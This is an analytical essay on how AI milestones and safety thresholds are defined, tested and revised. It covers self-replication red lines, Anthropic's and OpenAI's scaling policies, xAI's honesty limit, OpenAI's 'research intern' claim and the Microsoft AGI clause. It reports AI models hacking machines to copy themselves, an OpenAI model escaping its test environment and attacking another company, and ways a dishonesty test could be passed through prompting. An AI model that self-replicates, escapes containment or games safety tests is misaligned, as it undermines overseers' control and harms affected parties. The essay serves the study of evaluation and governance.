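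A breakdown like this gives earlier warning than a single line and shows which obstacles remain. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly sets "yellow lines" as early warnings ahead of the red ones. The 2026 update still treats self-replication as one of five main areas of risk.

However, an average over parts can mislead. A model that succeeds at the four parts 90%, 90%, 30% and 30% of the time averages 60%, but if it gets one attempt at each and the results are independent, it completes the whole sequence only about 7% of the time. With five attempts at each part, the chance rises to about 69%. A laboratory can allow endless retries, but a failed attempt in the outside world may alert somebody, so the right figure again depends on how much resistance the model meets.

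Testing for a list of component skills can also miss a model that can self-replicate, because the list assumes a particular route. Some RepliBench tasks involve passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider, but a model that can break into other people's computers does not need to buy computing power.

### What the 2026 studies add

The newer experiments use that other route. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, reported that models had broken into computers with deliberately planted security flaws and started working copies of themselves there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) gives success rates of 33% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 19% for a larger Qwen model. In one run, a single instruction led the smaller model to spread across computers in four countries in under three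 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 81%, but the researchers had asked it to install a Qwen model rather than copy itself, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. Qwen is presumably weaker, so this would not break even the wider form of the Beijing rule, which covers only new systems of similar or greater ability. What counts as a copy is uncertain in other ways too. *Personality self-replicators* points out that some AI agents are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, which tell a model how to behave. The weights of a model with 72 billion parameters take up roughly three million times as much space, at two bytes per parameter. Such an agent could spread without moving any weights, by using whatever model it finds.

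| | Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Palisade Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to where? | same computer | virtual machine on the same server | other computers, in one run across four countries |
| With whose resources? | supplied by the researchers | supplied, with login details | supplied, but the model had to break in |
| Against what resistance? | none | none beyond some missing software | planted security flaws |
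| For how long? | running at the end of the trial | until it answered a greeting | last copy still running when the researchers stopped |

Palisade's results answer the complaint about location and much of the complaint about access. The remaining objection is that the test environments put up little resistance. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared them to "soft jelly", and real networks often have monitoring and other protections that they lacked. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about an AI spreading by itself. In another experiment, reported in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, a different team built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around easily accessible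 AI models.

In October, Anthropic published tests on cheap internet-connected devices, which tend to be poorly secured. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. An average score across the steps would hide this weakness. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified tests with some of the security removed, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought such a replicator might be slow, doubling in number over days, but hard to stop. Their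 estimate concerns growth, as the 2017 concern did.

AI self-replication has therefore come much closer to the danger the red line was meant to guard against, although none of these studies describes an AI system spreading and persisting against real defenses. Pan and colleagues' early announcement has made that progress harder to communicate. In December 2024, they wrote that they had discovered "for the first time" that AI systems had passed the self-replication red line. Seventeen months later, news reports presented Palisade's much more worrying result as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication.

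## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, also had a self-replication threshold. If a model reached it, the company had to add stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not add them in time.

A capability-threshold policy names a dangerous capability, relies on tests that could show a model lacks it, and requires safeguards once the company can no longer rule it out. The tests are deliberately easier than the capability itself. A model that can't write a simple computer worm presumably can't spread across the internet, so failing that test is good evidence of safety. When a model passes, the company loses that evidence and must either add safeguards or find another reason to believe the model lacks the capability.

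### The current thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have thresholds for AI that can do or greatly speed up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is from 2025, and the company promised in August 2026 to revise it.

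| Policy | AI does the researchers' work | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | "double the rate of progress", observed or expected |
| Google DeepMind | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | use of AI has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
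| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | none |
| OpenAI, Critical | a "superhuman research-scientist" agent | a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speedup and Anthropic's a twofold one, while Google DeepMind gives no number. Even a twofold speedup is large. If a company triples its training compute in a normal year and its methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double that rate, the company would make two such years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

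To cross Anthropic's threshold, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Better methods come from both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. A company's staff could therefore work three times as fast as before without crossing the threshold.

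OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind requires a written safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels or uses it internally in high-risk ways.

Google DeepMind can only tell that a model has reached its acceleration level after progress has sped up. To get earlier warning, it sets "alert thresholds" below the critical ones. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the real danger, it may change the threshold. Anthropic has done something similar over the years by revising its policy.

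### Worms, then a day of programming

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed placeholder tasks for testing autonomous replication. One was to write a simple worm, and another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service and collect the access keys of people who used it. The tasks were meant to represent two to eight hours of an expert's work. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had replaced them with other tests before revising the policy, though on one reading the policy required the revision first. The company thought the new tests better measured work of that length.

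In October 2024 Anthropic demoted the replication threshold to a "checkpoint", defined by software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. It said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threat was, and now believed that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards. That judgment seems right, because the Fudan systems were far from being able to survive in the outside world.

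The same revision added a threshold for AI research. From March 2025, its lower level, "AI R&D-4", was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company also stopped specifying tests in advance, because they might miss new risks or give warnings too early. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

### The tests reach their ceiling

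The nonprofit METR has a measure that shows how quickly models got through the two-to-eight-hour range. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is five hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks.

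The best models had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached almost five hours. Developers were making models better at programming because customers wanted that, and this ordinary progress brought them into the checkpoint's range.

The measure then reached the limit of what its tasks could test. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. Too few tasks were long enough for the model to fail, and without failures nobody can tell at what task length its success rate drops to half.

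Anthropic's own tests had the same problem. In one, a model has to speed up code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. According to the Opus 4.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies the model), the model achieved a 427-fold speedup in an experimental harness, more than twice its result in the standard one. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out AI R&D-4.

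Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey instead. None of the 16 people surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published that month and found the survey weak because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 17% of all staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would lower that figure but wouldn't correct a mistake that employees share. METR agreed that the risk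 was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of reports that the model had automated a whole field of research.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it took one precaution that didn't depend on the survey by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have obliged it to write a similar analysis, so Anthropic did much of what the threshold required without declaring that a model had crossed it.

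### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace.

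| Date | What the autonomy or research threshold required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | early signs of autonomous replication | stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| October 2024 | software tasks of two to eight hours | more testing and faster preparation |
| March 2025 | all the work of an entry-level researcher | stronger safeguards and a case on misalignment risks |
| February 2026 | two years of AI progress in one | company plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
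| July 2026 | as before, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further | the same |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model and that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether such a condition holds.

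The rewrite also removed the entry-level researcher threshold just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. The current policy says earlier or more easily measured research thresholds might be sensible, but includes none. In Anthropic's defense, its main worry at the AI R&D-4 level was that models might sabotage work inside the company. The new policy has a separate threshold for sabotage, based on how much people rely on a model and what it can access. These are probably better signs of the danger than whether the model could do a junior employee's whole job.

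The July change is narrower. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI doubles it back to its old pace, then AI is doing as much research as people feared. The threshold is still not met, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A threshold met by expectation

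In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Webull's summary of the company's *Risk Report* (2026). The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below two and that Anthropic found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

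METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

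By then the main public evidence was how fast scores were rising on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's later estimate as roughly double the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. An index avoids the ceiling of any single test, but it still measures well-specified tasks, and it rises only after the research that produced the new models is finished. Outsiders also can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

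On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

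The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed because it expects to cross it, and no existing model has, that duty may not apply yet. Most of the other consequences are measures Anthropic had already planned, such as logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for signs of sabotage. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

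### Correcting a test or postponing a duty

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a company's threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honor thresholds even then, because otherwise a commitment binds them only when they already agree with it. Anthropic's record partly supports his prediction, since the 2024 and February 2026 revisions both removed a trigger that models were approaching and set the next one further away.

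But keeping a bad test also has drawbacks. If Anthropic had kept the worm and the fake service as triggers, it would have had to apply expensive security to models that posed little danger. Staff who see a false alarm lead to months of work may take the next alarm less seriously. And a company that can never revise its tests has a reason to make them vague from the start.

The 2024 change looks mostly like a correction. Anthropic gave a reason why the old abilities were less dangerous than it had thought, kept a checkpoint at the same task length, and added a threshold for a more serious danger. The change would have been more convincing if the company had revised the policy before swapping the tests.

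The February 2026 change is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic justified its softer promises by what competitors might do, an argument that doesn't depend on whether AI R&D-4 was a good measure. Nine months later, while trying to sell shares, the company declared the much higher threshold met, so it was not simply avoiding bad news. But by then, meeting the threshold had much milder consequences for it than it would have had under the old policy.

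### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in August 2026 and treated it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

In July, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High rather than Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". One possible answer is that Critical requires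 a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's use as an agent.

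According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by August 18 the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Both companies had tests that could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic used a survey instead and concluded in February that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. OpenAI applied its safeguards because it could not rule the ability out, which is how a rule-out test is supposed to work. If Astra turned out to be less capable than feared, OpenAI would have lost some weeks. The comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because a model had just shown what weak containment could lead to, and a hacking test can at least have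 a definite result. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement lacks that advantage. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

A company can avoid these arguments about judgment by setting a numerical threshold. In August 2025, xAI (2025) required that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK benchmark before it could be deployed. MASK asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressures it to lie and compares the answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 43%, so Grok 4 met the requirement.

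A developer might be able to pass by changing only the prompt. For example, if a model lies in 60% of the tests and an instruction to be honest prevents a quarter of those lies, the rate falls to 45% and the same model passes. The MASK paper reports that such an instruction reduced lying but didn't eliminate it. xAI's framework lists a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that tells its models not to deceive users, but it doesn't specify whether the test must include that prompt.

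Adding an instruction to the prompt is a legitimate fix if the goal is an honest product, because users talk to the model with its instructions in place and the limit applies to deployment. But xAI put the limit in its section on loss of control, where the concern is how a model tends to behave when it has a reason to deceive people. An instruction that the developer can add in a minute is weak protection against such behavior, and anyone who deploys the model with a different prompt can leave it out. A reader commenting on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that business customers can write their own prompts.

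The post's more basic complaint is that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that intended to cause serious harm could answer every question on the benchmark truthfully. The limit was also very lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and pass. For that reason, xAI may not have needed to use a prompt to get a failing model under the limit, and there is no public sign that it did.

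The loss-of-control section of xAI's June 2026 framework no longer mentions MASK or any numerical limit. It refers instead to an unnamed set of benchmarks, and xAI bases its final decision on "an overall judgment" (xAI, 2026). The old limit was easy to meet, but without it outsiders can no longer tell when a model has failed.

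## Milestones that companies set and judge themselves

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It had set itself this goal ten months earlier, and it also judged whether the goal had been met. Unlike the thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy, this goal created no duties for the company, and meeting it was good publicity.

### How the wording changed

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 that would use a lot of computing power to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" (OpenAI, 2025). CEO Sam Altman spoke of an "intern-level AI research assistant" and warned that the company might be completely wrong about the date. Neither explained how long the intern's tasks would be, how often it would succeed, or how anyone would know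 whether the company had met the goal. OpenAI also aimed for a fully automated researcher by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman wanted to build that system "and define what that means" rather than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

More detail came in March 2026. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. When an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would recognize the milestone, he distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its task has to be (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, transcript published by The Transcript Desk). He expected that people would ask a 2026 system to try a particular idea or run an evaluation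 differently, but wouldn't be able to tell it to "go improve model capability".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced success, defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| | Length of task | Help from people | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki and Altman, October 2025 | not stated | not stated | must "meaningfully accelerate" researchers |
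| Heaven, March 2026 | a few days of a person's work | "autonomous" | not stated |
| Pachocki, March 2026 | not stated | people supply specific ideas | not stated |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | includes a few days of a skilled researcher's work | "under human direction" | not part of the definition |

The length of the tasks and the need for specific instructions were therefore public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent an easy definition after seeing the results. But it left the effect on research out of the final wording and changed "autonomous" to "under human direction". That phrase could mean that a person sets the task and leaves, or corrects the system every hour.

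OpenAI also never specified a success rate. A system "can" do three-day tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten, but only the higher rate would be much use to a busy researcher.

### What the September figures measure

Most of the evidence in OpenAI's post is about how much its researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

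These figures measure activity. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent running time, which many agents accumulate in parallel. An agent that spends ten hours on a job and fails adds ten times as much to the total as one that finishes the same job in an hour. The dollar figure has a similar fault, because it would double if OpenAI doubled its prices.

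Such numbers measure activity, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of ability. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day a human researcher works. OpenAI used the same figure in *The work now within reach*, a business essay, to illustrate how more capable models make more work worth doing. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean that research was going 50 times as fast.

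The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. This measure is closer to research, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. Some experiments may also be pointless. The best informal evidence of ability is that researchers asked each other for technical help less often. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

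OpenAI measured ability more directly by using an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

That does not contradict the definition, which allows human direction. The bigger gap is in task length. Eight hours is one workday, and the text of the post gives no success rate for tasks of a few days, the most demanding part of the definition. The analysis also excludes sessions whose outcome was unclear, which is statistically reasonable. But researchers often can't tell whether an idea has worked, so the excluded sessions may include much of the work that most resembles research. The researchers also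 chose what to delegate, so the rates don't apply to their work as a whole.

### The November update

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the new rates for tasks that agents finished without any human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
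|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are much better for judging an intern than other measures, which had been misleading. In October 2025, Pachocki estimated that the models could handle tasks of about five hours, because they matched the best people in a programming olympiad. Five months later, agents finished only about one in eight research tasks of roughly that length on their own.

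The new figures stop at eight hours, but METR's curve for success against task length gives a rough estimate for longer tasks. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the curve to the October rates, it predicts about 18% unaided success on a task of three workdays, or 24 hours. The March rates would give about 4%. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and real three-day tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. Still, it would be fair to claim that a system like this can do *some* three-day tasks, though it would fail most of them unless somebody stepped in.

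Part of the improvement may come from a change in what researchers delegated. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a team delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from 10% of its requests to 40%, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents had not improved. People who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of better models from that of better delegation.

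By October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400, four times the August figure, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of ... research tasks* that the heaviest users' daily use was worth up to $23,000.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If that answer is accurate, six people with agents can do about as much as ten without them, which makes each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. That would be a large effect, but far less than 5.7 extra workdays per person would suggest. METR has found staff surveys of this kind unreliable, so even 1.7 may be too high.

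### Did OpenAI reach its goal?

OpenAI was fairly careful about its own numbers. In the September post, it called the measurements preliminary and warned that progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. People still set priorities and judge results, and high-level planning makes up very little of what agents produce. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

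The critics mainly object that OpenAI judged its own milestone. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) accepts that the figures are probably accurate, but notes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, suspects that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, has become OpenAI's "new AGI".

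Gear Live prefers to track whether better models arrive faster than before. Outsiders can see this, but release dates also depend on computing power, competition and safety. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer, so slower releases that autumn would not have shown that the agents were useless.

OpenAI probably met the letter of its definition. The agents finish many well-defined tasks, and a definition with no success rate requires little more. The published evidence doesn't establish that they can reliably do a few days' work, which most people would expect of an "intern". In other ways the word may understate their abilities. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", but they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, something few human interns do.

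The agents probably also speed up research, as the original goal required, though OpenAI's September evidence for this was largely its own staff's impressions. The company could have made the claim much stronger at any time since October 2025, even six weeks before the deadline, by publishing a success rate for three-day tasks and a limit on interventions.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify what he was counting or whose code he meant, so the forecast is harder to check than it looks, even though it has a number and a date.

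Suppose a small company merges 10,000 lines of code into its product in a month, meaning that it accepts them into the shared program. AI writes 9,000 of them, mostly routine tests, and the engineers write the other 1,000, the difficult part that customers pay for.

| What we count | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Merged changes | 30 | 20 | 60% |
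| Hours an engineer would need to write it | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Added revenue | $20,000 | $80,000 | 20% |

All four are reasonable readings of "how much of the code AI writes", and only one gives 90%. A count of lines could go even higher if it included scripts that someone runs once and deletes. The count also depends on whether a line that a model suggested and a person corrected is counted as written by AI.

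AI's share of the code can be high even if people write as much as before. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share goes from zero to 90%.

Amodei's forecast was wrong if it covered the software industry in general, which is the natural reading. In April 2025, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said AI had written 20 to 30% of the code in its repositories, and the industry was still far below 90% five months later. In October 2025, Amodei argued that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That may be right, but it is a much easier standard to meet, since the developer of a coding model is likely to be among its heaviest users.

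Anthropic has since published firmer figures. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At that volume, an engineer who still typed as much code as in 2024 would have typed only about 2% of the total, so a share above 90% doesn't show how much less engineers type.

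By Anthropic's other measure, Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, this index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, and "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplies some of the ratings itself, which is an obvious weakness. But the gap between 26% and 90% is about what we should expect, because writing code is only part of the work and Claude can write code without leading the task.

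### More code and more finished software

Code is useful only once it works as part of something larger. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to test how much of the gain from AI coding tools reaches that point. The firms adopted the tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

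Both simple coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before the company accepts it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to writing code, 20 to review and 40 to planning, testing and everything else. If AI makes writing code ten times as fast but review then takes 50% longer, the total is 4 + 30 + 40 = 74 hours. The team can then produce only about 35% more features in the same time.

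Counts of research output have the same problem. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, so a first-day count of manuscripts would have overstated the progress. The November report on research acceleration lists "lines of code changed" under the heading "Outputs".

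Measuring the final product avoids some of this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks about twice as fast as in the past, probably mostly because of AI assistance. The comparison with the code figures is loose, because better models also depend on computing power and data. But code per engineer rose to 45 times its earlier level while the pace of progress roughly doubled, so a forecast of code volume would have predicted the pace of research poorly.

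### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft attached financial consequences to a milestone that OpenAI would judge itself. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, so it could end some of its largest investor's rights by declaring success. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that left much room for disagreement.

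In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, and the test protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI early. But profit is a poor sign of AGI. Microsoft itself earned about $100 billion in its 2025 financial year by selling software and cloud services. OpenAI could reach the threshold without AGI, through a popular chatbot and a lot of advertising. It could also build an AGI and earn little because competitors had one too. The reported wording also left some room for judgment, since someone has to estimate what a system *could* earn.

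In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify that OpenAI had achieved AGI, a milestone that would change how the companies shared technology and revenue (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). This was an improvement because neither company could now settle the matter alone. However, they did not publish any criteria for the panel, and independent experts disagree about AGI as much as anyone.

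The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. On April 27 they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. There is no public report of the panel making a ruling.

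Dates and a payment cap leave the companies much less to argue about, and OpenAI can no longer gain by declaring AGI early. But the contract's terms no longer depend on AGI, the event the clause was written for. If OpenAI built an AGI in 2027, Microsoft's license and its share of revenue would continue on the same terms.

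## How the cases compare

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the term AGI, which the companies had not defined well enough to apply. Most of the other milestones had different weaknesses. The table sorts them by shortcut and lists the adjudicator and the missing condition.

| Shortcut | Case | Missing condition | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the task | Loebner Prize, 1991 | judges may raise any topic | ten members of the public |
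| Exploiting the judge | Eugene Goostman, 2014 | the program must seem as human as a real person | the event's organizers |
| Exploiting the test environment | Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, 2018 | no saved states or exactly repeatable play | its developers |
| Buying a score with search | first ARC contest, 2020 | puzzles that no fixed list of operations can solve | automatic scoring on hidden puzzles |
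| Buying a score with search | AlphaGeometry, 2024 | a comparison with random guessing | its developers |
| Adding help through the harness | Gemini in Pokémon Blue, 2025 | a list of permitted aids | nobody formally |
| Scaling an input that stands for ability | US threshold for biological models, 2023 | anything about dangerous training data | developers, by counting operations |
| Leaving key words undefined | self-replication red line, 2024 | where the copy runs, on whose resources, against what resistance, for how long | the researchers who ran the test |
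| Leaving key words undefined | "90% of code", 2025 | whose code, and how to count it | the CEO who made the forecast |
| Counting activity | OpenAI's research intern, 2026 | a success rate on three-day tasks | OpenAI |

A few cases don't fit this pattern. The claim about the ten Erdős problems was wrong about what was new, Nvidia designed chips to stay under a limit, and the main problem with the companies' safety thresholds was that the tests had become too easy. Nobody has found a shortcut that would explain the 2025 Olympiad medals.

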